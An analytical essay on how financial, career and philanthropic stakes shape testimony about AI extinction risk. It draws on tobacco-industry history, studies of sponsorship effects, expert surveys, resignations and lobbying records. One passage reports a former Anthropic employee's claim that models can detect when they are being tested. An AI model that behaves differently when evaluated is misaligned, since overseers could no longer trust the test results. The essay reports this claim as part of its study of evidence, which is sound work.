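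Six weeks after the hearing, LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "massive corporate lobbying", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, was spending heavily on language models, so it gained little commercially when he said that they could barely reason. In late 2025 he left to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, which is developing an alternative to language models, and his opinion became a reason to invest in the company. He held that opinion before he started the company, which counts in his favour, just as Amodei's worries in 2013 count in Amodei's favour.

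Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has much more money at stake. He owns roughly 3.5% of the company, a holding worth about $175 billion when Nvidia's value reached $5 trillion in October 2025. In June 2025 he said in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. They also disagree about export controls. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion as a result. Anthropic wants tighter controls of this kind, which would slow its Chinese competitors, so each man has a financial reason for his position.

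The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in many AI companies, including OpenAI, Mistral and xAI. Because it owns stakes in rival developers, it can profit whichever of them wins, but a rule that slowed them all would cost it money. It also spends heavily on elections. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, argued in December 2024 that governments should regulate AI in new ways only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Those risks are worth understanding, but AI companies hold much of the information needed to do so, and they may not publish it unless a rule makes them.

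Sacks sold some of his investments when he became President Trump's AI adviser. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he or his firm, Craft Ventures, had kept at least 449 holdings in companies with ties to AI. Sacks disputed the article, and the White House had given him ethics waivers. When Coxon left Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, Sacks said Anthropic must pause its share listing until someone had investigated the claims, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Since Sacks had spent a year calling similar warnings fear-mongering, his demand looks more like an attack on Anthropic than a change of mind.

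The administration he advised has its own reasons to want a calm public. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* describes Vice President J.D. Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris as a sign that US policy was moving from AI safety to AI opportunity. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of that year, although he thought other spending would have replaced some of it. Trump therefore has a lot to lose from a slowdown in AI, and he has called talk of the danger a hoax.

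Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive, described Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". His department was in a court dispute with Anthropic over the military use of the company's models, and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere. Officials like Michael are supposed to weigh testimony from people with a stake in the outcome, but they have interests too, and nobody cross-examines them before they decide.

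### How tobacco companies manufactured doubt

An industry can protect itself by persuading officials that the safety of its product is still an open question, even if it can't persuade them that the product is safe. Tobacco companies did this for decades. Abdalla and Abdalla use that history as a guide to what technology companies might do.

In 1952, *Reader's Digest* told its large readership about studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies privately accepted the studies' conclusions. In 1954, as demand fell, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health above every other business consideration and to co-operate with those who protected it. They also set up a committee to fund independent research.

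The method works first by raising the standard of proof. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that "we should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". This standard can reverse a decision, even though it sounds like ordinary caution. In the earlier example, audits combined with strict liability would remove 15% of a harm of 1,000 units, or 150 units, at a cost of 5. The rule is worth having if the chance of the danger is above 5/150, or about 3.3%. A regulator who puts the chance at 10% should adopt it and expect to gain 10 units. If a witness persuades this regulator to wait for 95% certainty, the regulator will not adopt the rule, even though their estimate of the danger has not changed.

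Next, the industry pays for research that keeps the question open. Lawyers, rather than scientists, usually chose which projects the tobacco companies' research council would support. They rejected proposals based on the premise that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive, and looked for projects linking lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Much of that work was good, so the companies could get what they wanted without asking scientists to falsify results.

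The companies then used the research as evidence of disagreement and of their own good faith. An executive at Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker, had explained the purpose in a 1969 memo, writing that "doubt is our product." In 1986 the council boasted that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers, and that eminent scientists considered the questions about smoking unresolved. The spending averaged about $4 million a year, very little for an industry that size. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

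All this gave the companies more time. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes until 2009, 55 years after the Frank Statement. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

Green's "always" is too strong, since officials sometimes ask for proof because they need it. The tobacco companies acted dishonestly because they told the public that the question was open when they privately believed otherwise. Outsiders learned this mainly from documents that lawsuits forced the companies to release, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had defrauded the public. An AI executive who doubts the danger both in public and in private is not being dishonest in this way, even when using the same words.

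### How much sponsorship changes conclusions

The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored research to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than independent research does. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured it in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). They collected 106 review articles and checked whether their authors had links to the tobacco industry, such as funding or participation in its events. Assessors rated the quality of the articles without knowing who had written them.

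| Authors' links to the tobacco industry | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known link | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| No known link | 75 | 10 | 13% |

Barnes and Bero also checked whether an article's quality, topic, year or peer review could explain its conclusion, but only a link to the industry did. After they adjusted for the other factors, the odds that an article would call passive smoking harmless were about 88 times higher if an author had such a link. That figure is very uncertain because there were so few articles, but even the low end of its range was 16.

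Because passive smoking is harmful, the table shows how often each group gave false reassurance. A generous assumption is that every author would have called it harmless if it had been. On that assumption, an author without a link was about 7.5 times (1/0.13) as likely to conclude "not harmful" if passive smoking was safe as if it was dangerous. For an author with a link, the ratio was only about 1.07 (1/0.94), so a reader who knew about the link should have ignored the conclusion almost entirely.

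The effect is much smaller in medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50% of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67% of sponsored ones would. Flaws of the kind that standard checks detect did not explain the difference. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often, so people who read only the conclusions are more easily misled than those who look at the data.

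Neither study proves that money changed anyone's mind. Tobacco companies could look for scientists who already agreed with them, and drug companies may pay to test the products most likely to work. This matters for deciding whether to blame the researcher, but much less for deciding how far to believe the conclusion, which is unreliable either way.

Risk testimony is probably more like the tobacco reviews than like drug trials. Witnesses, like review authors, choose which evidence to stress, whereas a trial follows a written plan and produces numbers that a regulator can inspect. This is another reason to discount an executive's opinion more than a test result, provided officials can see how the company ran the test.

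### The evidence in AI

Studies of AI research have mostly counted ties to companies, without comparing what people with and without such ties conclude. Abdalla and Abdalla looked at the workshops on ethics and fairness at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, from 2015 to 2019. All but one had at least one organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a large technology company. The exception was about finance and featured the heads of AI at four big banks. Casper and colleagues later found that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2023. Their large presence is unsurprising, since they employ many excellent researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla also cite more troubling evidence, leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

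*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a seventeen-author call for a high standard of evidence, is the best-documented case of undisclosed interests in AI policy. It listed only its authors' university affiliations. According to Casper and colleagues, five of them had company ties: Joelle Pineau was at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but it did not name the companies.

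Most of the same authors, with several new ones, published a revised version in July 2025. This time they listed company posts, including some beyond the five. One of the original authors was working part-time at Meta, and another was a consultant to Nvidia. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had misused uncertainty to prevent regulation, and said that policymakers should not remain idle. They also recommended that governments make large AI companies disclose more about safety and protect outsiders who test their models. People who wanted only to delay regulation would hardly have asked for new duties on companies that some of them worked for. The 2024 article still deserved criticism for leaving out the company posts, because officials who read it could not have known to ask about them.

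Casper and colleagues have commitments of their own. One of them, David Krueger, came up with the idea for the one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman signed in 2023. In their paper, they invite readers to guess whether quotations come from the AI debate or from older fights over tobacco and climate change. One quotation comes from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. The game shows that calls for more evidence sound much the same whoever makes them, but not that Lofgren was wrong.

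Companies that warn about AI can also offer reassurance. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that developers use safety techniques to keep binding rules away. The paper borrows two categories from the law professor Tim Wu. "Mechanisms of avoidance" place an activity outside an existing law, as when a company trains a model on artificial data and argues that privacy law does not apply. "Mechanisms of change" influence future laws, and safety tests can serve this purpose. Developers make voluntary promises look sufficient by describing their tests as rigorous enough to reveal when a model has become dangerous. But they also call the science of testing "nascent", which makes legislation look premature. OpenAI did so in a 2023 submission to the US government, as did Amodei in a 2024 letter about SB 1047, where he wrote that the immaturity of the science was a reason "not to legislate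 too prescriptively, too early".

The two claims do not contradict each other, because a test can be good enough to guide a company's engineers and still too crude to write into law. But a legislature could avoid this problem by requiring companies to test their models and publish the results, without prescribing the method. Anthropic was also less hostile to SB 1047 than the quotation suggests. It told California's governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed the bill. Yew and Judge add that the techniques may work well as protection, but they complain that officials hear about the protection and overlook the legal advantage that comes with it.

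Google asked the European Union to exempt open-source software from its AI Act, arguing that such software was critical to innovation, and the final law does so with some exceptions. Meta calls its Llama models open source, though experts dispute whether they qualify. A company that gains from such an exemption has a strong interest in how lawmakers define open source.

### When reassurance is right

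People who benefit from reassuring others about AI risk are sometimes right. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. A Meta executive who had testified that GPT-2 was harmless would have been right. LeCun's statement that open models had done little harm was also reasonable in 2023, though it could not show that stronger models would be safe.

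Some people who offer reassurance have little obvious reason to. Marcus, who had urged senators not to trust AI companies, said in September 2026 that cyberattacks and disinformation were serious risks, but that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed everyone, The Next Web reported. He would gain much less from light rules than Huang would, so his doubts about extinction deserve more weight. (They are not free of interest either, since he has built much of his reputation on doubting what language models can do.)

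The funding effect is a reason to check a reassuring claim before relying on it, but it cannot show the claim is false. In Barnes and Bero's study, ten reviews by authors with no known link to the tobacco industry wrongly called passive smoking harmless, and two by authors with a link did not.

Checking takes information, and to decide when to wait for it, Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by making them register large models or report accidents. Weak evidence of danger can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone an accident-reporting rule, which would supply the missing evidence. Companies object that such rules are a burden and could lead to stricter ones. But reporting is a much smaller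 burden than a ban, and a company that sincerely believes its models are harmless should expect to have little to report. Stricter rules would follow only if legislators concluded from the reports that they were necessary.

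## Careers, funding and beliefs as stakes

Marcus's reputation as a sceptic gives him a mostly non-financial interest. Medical researchers have argued for years about whether such interests count as conflicts of interest. The answer matters for testimony about AI risk because many witnesses have spent years publicly defending one view of AI.

### Whether a belief can be a conflict

In *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco*, a 2005 Scottish case about a lifelong smoker, the tobacco company had paid its experts well, while the experts on the other side worked for free. The judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, thought the unpaid experts were more biased because they had devoted their careers to their research. He ruled for the company.

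Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that treating nonfinancial interests as conflicts is a mistake that helps people with money at stake. They point out that every scientist has beliefs, training and a career. If all of these count as conflicts, conflicts seem too common to do anything about except list them, and owning shares seems no worse for an expert than having opinions. Lisa Bero had earlier measured the effect of funding on reviews of passive smoking.

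Three suggested rules of thumb help tell a conflict from an ordinary interest. First, a person can in theory get rid of a conflict, for example by selling shares, but cannot get rid of an ordinary interest such as an education. Second, a conflict pushes in a predictable direction, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a question. Third, a conflict can spread well beyond one person, because a sponsor can pay for the same view to appear in many places.

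Bero and Grundy also cite an analysis of the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees. Each time an expert stood aside because of an "intellectual" conflict, the resulting decision favoured industry, and no expert had been excluded for supporting a drug. A Senate committee would make the same error if it excluded Bengio for signing the call for a pause but heard from a chip executive who had disclosed his shares.

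In *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research*, Bauer, Orchard and colleagues (2025) examined 206 papers and found that 96% treated non-financial interests as conflicts. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost half of the papers were editorials, letters and other commentary, only 3% discussed actual cases, and people who think non-financial conflicts are an empty idea have little reason to write about them.

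Bauer and colleagues describe three articles on abortion that the publisher Sage retracted. Several of the authors had connections with anti-abortion organisations but had declared no conflict of interest, and a later review found errors in the data analysis and misleading presentation. Disclosing these connections would have given readers a reason to check the analysis sooner. But Bauer and colleagues also report that people who have worked longest in a field tend to have the strongest views, so those with the fewest non-financial interests probably know the least.

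A workable rule for regulators is to count a stake if an identifiable gain for the witness depends on what officials conclude. *Beyond Money*, an article on conscientious objection in medicine, reports that the English health service's rules similarly recognise non-financial interests only where a person benefits, for example through a better professional reputation.

Under this rule, a grant, job or appointment is a stake if it becomes more likely when officials agree with the witness, and a reputation is a stake if their agreement would visibly improve it. A sincere conviction that AI is dangerous, or that it is harmless, is not a stake. Officials invite experts to hear their convictions, and a senator who discounted a witness for having one would be discounting the testimony because of its content.

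The rule misses some real bias. The legal scholar Marc Rodwin would also count conflicting loyalties as conflicts of interest. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* includes allegiance to a particular viewpoint among these loyalties, and people do defend their old opinions even when nobody is paying them to. But almost every expert on AI has some allegiance, and nobody can measure it from outside. Asking witnesses what evidence would change their minds is a better response to allegiance than giving their testimony less weight.

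### Who gains from worry and who gains from calm

Safety researchers study how to keep AI systems under human control, and their field grows when officials are worried. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and recruited staff from companies and universities. Researchers who had told ministers that the danger was serious were helping to create jobs that their friends, students or colleagues might fill. This is an identifiable gain, but it does not reward unlimited pessimism, because nobody pays for research on a problem that research cannot help with. The field gains most by saying that the danger is grave and that more money would reduce it.

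Researchers who study bias, surveillance and working conditions compete with the safety field for attention and grants. One of the best known is Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. (She said Google fired her, and Google said she resigned.) She then founded a research institute with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. In March 2023 she and her co-authors on that paper responded to the call for a pause by saying that the important harms were already happening and that talk of powerful future AI distracted from them. If a legislature has time for only one AI bill, her field gains if legislators accept this argument, and the safety field gains if they reject it. Gebru had also lost a job over her criticism of AI, which should count in her favour, as it does for people who leave a company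 over the risk of extinction.

Employees of frontier developers own shares that would lose value if development stopped, but one employee's testimony puts less of that money at risk than critics tend to assume. If an engineer holds $3 million in shares, a pause would halve their value, and the engineer's testimony raises the chance of a pause by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss is 0.001 × $1.5 million, or $1,500. Losing a job that pays $400,000 a year would be far worse, so fear of the employer is a stronger reason to keep quiet than fear for the share price. A chief executive has many more shares and much more influence over officials, so the expected loss is much larger.

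Shares can still affect what the engineer believes, as assigned roles affected beliefs in Babcock and colleagues' experiment on lawsuits. Anthropic seems to have considered this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company's interviewers had asked job candidates how they would feel if the stock went to zero. One candidate wrote anonymously online that they had admitted they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. The question might identify people who care little about money, but only until candidates learn which answer interviewers want.

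Some staff openly acknowledge financial motives. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Common Dreams quoted him as saying that they build it anyway because of "a mixture of commercial incentives and a belief that they are in a race" with less responsible developers. The belief about a race may be true, but it also gives anyone who wants to keep the job a convenient reason to stay.

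### Philanthropic money in Washington

In October 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was the main funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI policy in Congress, government departments and think tanks. Open Philanthropy gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics told Politico that the foundation's network was steering Washington's attention toward remote catastrophes, and toward licensing rules that might protect OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was independent and that the foundation had no part in choosing or placing the fellows.

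Congress has long accepted staff paid by outside organizations. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed fellows there since 1973, and in December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for some of the association's AI fellows. Anyone who objects to Horizon's fellows because of who pays them should object to these too, since the companies had a more direct financial interest in AI rules than a foundation has.

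The foundation did have financial ties to the industry, though. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, and he went to work for Anthropic in 2025. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 and has since moved that stake into a non-profit vehicle. A rise in Anthropic's share price no longer makes him richer, but it does leave more money for the causes he supports. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

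The donors' general interest in alarming officials is weak by the test of identifiable gain, because they earn nothing from doing so. Their link to Anthropic, however, gives them a narrower interest in rules that suit the company. A fellow's salary does not depend on what a senator decides, but the fellow's next job may come from an organisation that the same foundation funds.

Bero and Grundy's point about sponsors applies even if nobody profits. Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI safety, and it has supported researchers, think tanks, fellows and advocacy groups. If a professor, a think tank and a committee's staff all depend on that donor, they are no more independent of each other than colleagues at one company. This is true even if the donor only chose people who were already worried about AI risk.

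### What surveys show about employers and concern

A large survey might show a difference between company researchers and academics if working for an AI company made people exaggerate the danger or play it down. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. 2,778 people took part, 15% of those who received the invitation. The 2022 round had 738 participants and a response rate of 17%.

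One version of the main question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer in 2023 was 5%. The median was also 5% for a version limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for one that specified human inability to control advanced AI. On these extinction questions, researchers in industry and researchers in academia each had a median of 5%.

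Everyone also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The medians by employer were as follows.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |

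Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes and no less worried about the worst one. This is useful evidence against the theory that companies invented the fear, but "industry" covers far more than frontier developers, so we can learn little from it about the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic, whose stakes are the largest. Industry's share of respondents was also only 61% of its share of non-respondents.

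Concerned researchers may have been more likely to reply to AI Impacts' surveys. In the organization's *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts that safety researchers are probably over-represented but argues that they are too few to matter. Only about 10% of participants said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5% among those who had given it little or no thought, so the headline figure does not depend on the participants who had thought about it most.

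AI Impacts also has a stake, since Open Philanthropy helped pay for the survey. Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please a funder, and that much of the money went to participants to reduce bias. Her second point is strong, but the first is weaker because money may be easy to find precisely when rich donors are worried about AI. A critic can also trust the answers and still object to the choice of question. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism and drew attention away from urgent present problems.

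Survey estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates gave estimates almost a million times lower when the question included examples of unlikely events. Small differences between groups in such surveys therefore mean very little. Alexander uses the 2024 AI Impacts survey to argue that unaffiliated experts share the companies' fears. In that survey, 72% of the 1,580 participants wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

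University and industry experts differ more when asked about the companies. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States, conducted between August and October 2024. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The results describe only the people who replied. Company staff might be defending their employers, or they might know about precautions that university experts don't see. They might also have taken the job because they already trusted the industry.

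That last possibility, self-selection, makes all such comparisons hard to interpret. Imagine 1,000 young researchers, of whom 200 put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and 800 put it at 2%. Suppose that 36 of the worried ones and four of the others go into AI safety. The average estimate is then about 27% among safety researchers and 7% among everyone else, even though no one's job has changed their estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a gap of this sort. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% before it began, ten times the figure from AI Impacts on a similar question.

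Differences in knowledge could produce the same pattern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, so some may be calm because they have not heard the arguments. Grace and colleagues found a median extinction estimate of 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question. What these people learned may have raised their estimates, or they may have thought about the question because they were already afraid.

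The 2022 forecasting study that Grace and colleagues cite has the same ambiguity. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 4.75% among specialists in existential risk, 3% among AI experts, and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The superforecasters had the least career interest in the answer and probably the least knowledge of AI.

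Self-selection can also hide a real effect of employment. People who fear AI may refuse to work for a company that builds it, or they may join Anthropic because they fear it. If salaries made staff calmer while recruitment brought in worried people, the two effects could cancel out, leaving equal medians in industry and academia. Separating them would require surveying the same researchers before and after they changed jobs.

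### Warnings at a personal price

A few people have given something up to warn about AI, which makes a financial motive less plausible. How much they gave up varies widely.

Hinton was 75, already wealthy and close to retirement when he left Google in May 2023, so he probably gave up little by leaving. His remarks about his own work are better evidence of his motives. His reputation rests on the methods behind modern AI, and celebrating them would have been easier if he wanted glory. Instead, he told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted them.

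Kokotajlo took a much larger risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. By refusing to sign its agreement, he could have lost shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to cancel departing employees' shares, so he did not lose them, but he could not have known that when he refused.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an interview published the day after he announced his departure, he said that staff had to stay six months before receiving any equity. If he had waited two more months, he could have left with shares and issued the same warning. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. He still owned OpenAI equity, which a cynic might see as a motive for attacking Anthropic, but a slowdown would hurt those shares too.

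Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would do so under pressure. He also reported that models can now detect when people are testing them, and that his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone. His testimony is therefore good evidence of opinion inside the companies and of how their models behave, but not of misconduct. His forecast needs the same support as anyone else's.

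Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He publicly backed Coxon while keeping his job, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people saw his post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

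The two halves of the post deserve different weight. Anthropic's leaders had been warning about extinction for years, so an employee risked little by repeating the warning. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes him as saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That is an uncomfortable admission for a company that markets itself as the careful one, particularly from the person in charge of alignment. Even so, he added that Anthropic was trying its best, and a head of alignment gains if people conclude that alignment needs more money.

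Giving up a job to warn the public shows that a person is sincere, but the people who do so are a self-selected group. Fortune (2026) noted that such resignations are not uncommon in the industry. Suppose that AI companies employ 5,000 people who might resign with a public warning, and that each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year if there is no serious danger and a 0.5% chance if there is. The chance of at least one such resignation is over 99% in both cases, so a regulator can learn almost nothing about the danger from a single one. The number of resignations would be more informative, since the expected number is 5 if there is no serious danger and 25 if there is. Newspapers make the problem worse, because they have no reason to interview an engineer who looked at the same evidence and stayed.

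This problem is somewhat smaller when colleagues who stay agree with the person who left. According to The Next Web, Marks said that concern at AI developers generally increases with seniority. If he is right, the people with the most shares to lose are often the most afraid, and the worry extends beyond a few unhappy newcomers. However, early employees of Anthropic may have joined because they were already afraid, and nobody has published figures that would confirm his impression.

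People who leave can also gain a new career, as Kokotajlo did, or fame, as Coxon did when his post drew more than 100 million views within days. But few people would give up millions of dollars for fame alone. A regulator can reasonably treat the resignation as evidence of sincerity, and give less weight to what the person says a year later, when a salary or reputation may depend on the warning.

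### How pay and dismissal can silence warnings

Companies can influence the evidence by penalising critics financially. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed were forbidden to mention that the agreement existed. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales in which staff could sell their shares, which were not traded on a stock exchange.

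Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to earned equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to carry out the threat. Some had Altman's signature, though this does not prove that he had read them closely. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

The threat could work without OpenAI ever cancelling a share, because people who sign and stay silent give the company no reason to punish them. It also made silence less informative. Suppose a departing safety researcher would criticise the company with probability 0.6 after seeing something alarming and 0.1 otherwise. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and would lower a regulator's estimate of the chance that the researcher saw something alarming from 10% to under 5%. If an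 agreement stops nine out of ten critics in both cases, the ratio rises to 0.94/0.99, or about 0.95, and the estimate falls only to about 9.5%. A regulator who did not know about OpenAI's agreements would therefore have been far too reassured by its former employees' silence.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Daniel Kokotajlo, asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against people who raise concerns about risk. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

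Dismissal is a more direct way for a company to lose critics, and outsiders find it harder to judge. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

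The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI wants customers and investors to trust it, and the researchers want to keep their reputations and find other work. A company is entitled to guard its secrets, and some information about a powerful model could be dangerous if it leaked. But an evaluator can't check a company well if it learns only what the company approves. It would help an investigator to know exactly what METR received, whether the written rules clearly forbade it, and whether OpenAI had fired other people for similar breaches unrelated to safety.

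Employees still at OpenAI have to decide how to behave without those answers. Even if the company acted properly, a cautious researcher may now tell an evaluator less. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids developers to punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR.

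## Checking testimony against lobbying, spending and investor filings

An official who cannot count on a company's staff to contradict it can still compare what the company tells different people. AI companies talk to investors, customers, voters and foreign governments as well as to the Senate, and an exaggeration that helps with one audience may be expensive with another. Amodei says Anthropic would pass this test. In a long post on X in December 2026, he wrote that the company had argued for the same things everywhere as in its published frameworks and essays. (The full text is in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from a Chinese news site.)

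### How the comparison works

Suppose that a company's stated estimate of a danger equals its real belief plus a bias that depends on how the audience can help or harm it. If the company has the same evidence both times but tells senators that the chance of a serious accident is 20% and tells investors that it is 5%, the gap of 15 percentage points is the difference between the two biases. The company's real belief is the same in both statements, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

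If the company gains from alarm in the Senate and from calm among investors, its belief probably lies between 5% and 20%, though the gap does not show which figure is closer. If it told both audiences 20%, its statement to investors would be more persuasive, because it had a reason to give them a lower figure.

Comparing what someone tells different audiences doesn't reveal a bias that affects every statement equally. An executive who sincerely believes whatever suits the company will repeat it to every audience, so consistency is better evidence against lying than against self-serving belief. Audiences also ask different questions, and people change their minds, so the fairest comparisons involve statements on the same issue made at about the same time.

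| Company | In public | In private, in drafts or with money | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022–2023 | Altman asked the US Senate for licences and tests before release | Asked EU officials not to treat models like GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves | Poor |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Spoke in favour of New York's RAISE Act when the governor signed it | Its president helped to fund a group that opposed the Act's sponsor | Poor, if his money reflects the company's wishes |
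| Google | Its chief executive wrote in 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate | Asked EU officials to put the strictest duties on whoever applies a model, not on its developer | Mixed |
| Meta | Argued for open models and light rules | Funded groups that support state candidates friendly to AI companies | Good |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Amodei opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws | Lobbied against the administration's policies | Good |
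| Anthropic, 2026 | Said the government should be able to block dangerous models, and that federal law should override state law only narrowly | Circulated a draft bill with a high bar for blocking and a broad override | Mixed |

### OpenAI and the European rules

In June 2023 *Time* published documents about OpenAI's lobbying on the European Union's draft AI Act, obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. Some lawmakers wanted the act to classify general-purpose AI systems as high-risk, which would have brought duties on transparency and human oversight. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a white paper in which it argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat such models as high-risk by default, though it did put some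 lighter duties on their makers.

Altman also applied some pressure in public. Eight days after he asked senators for a licensing agency, he said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days.

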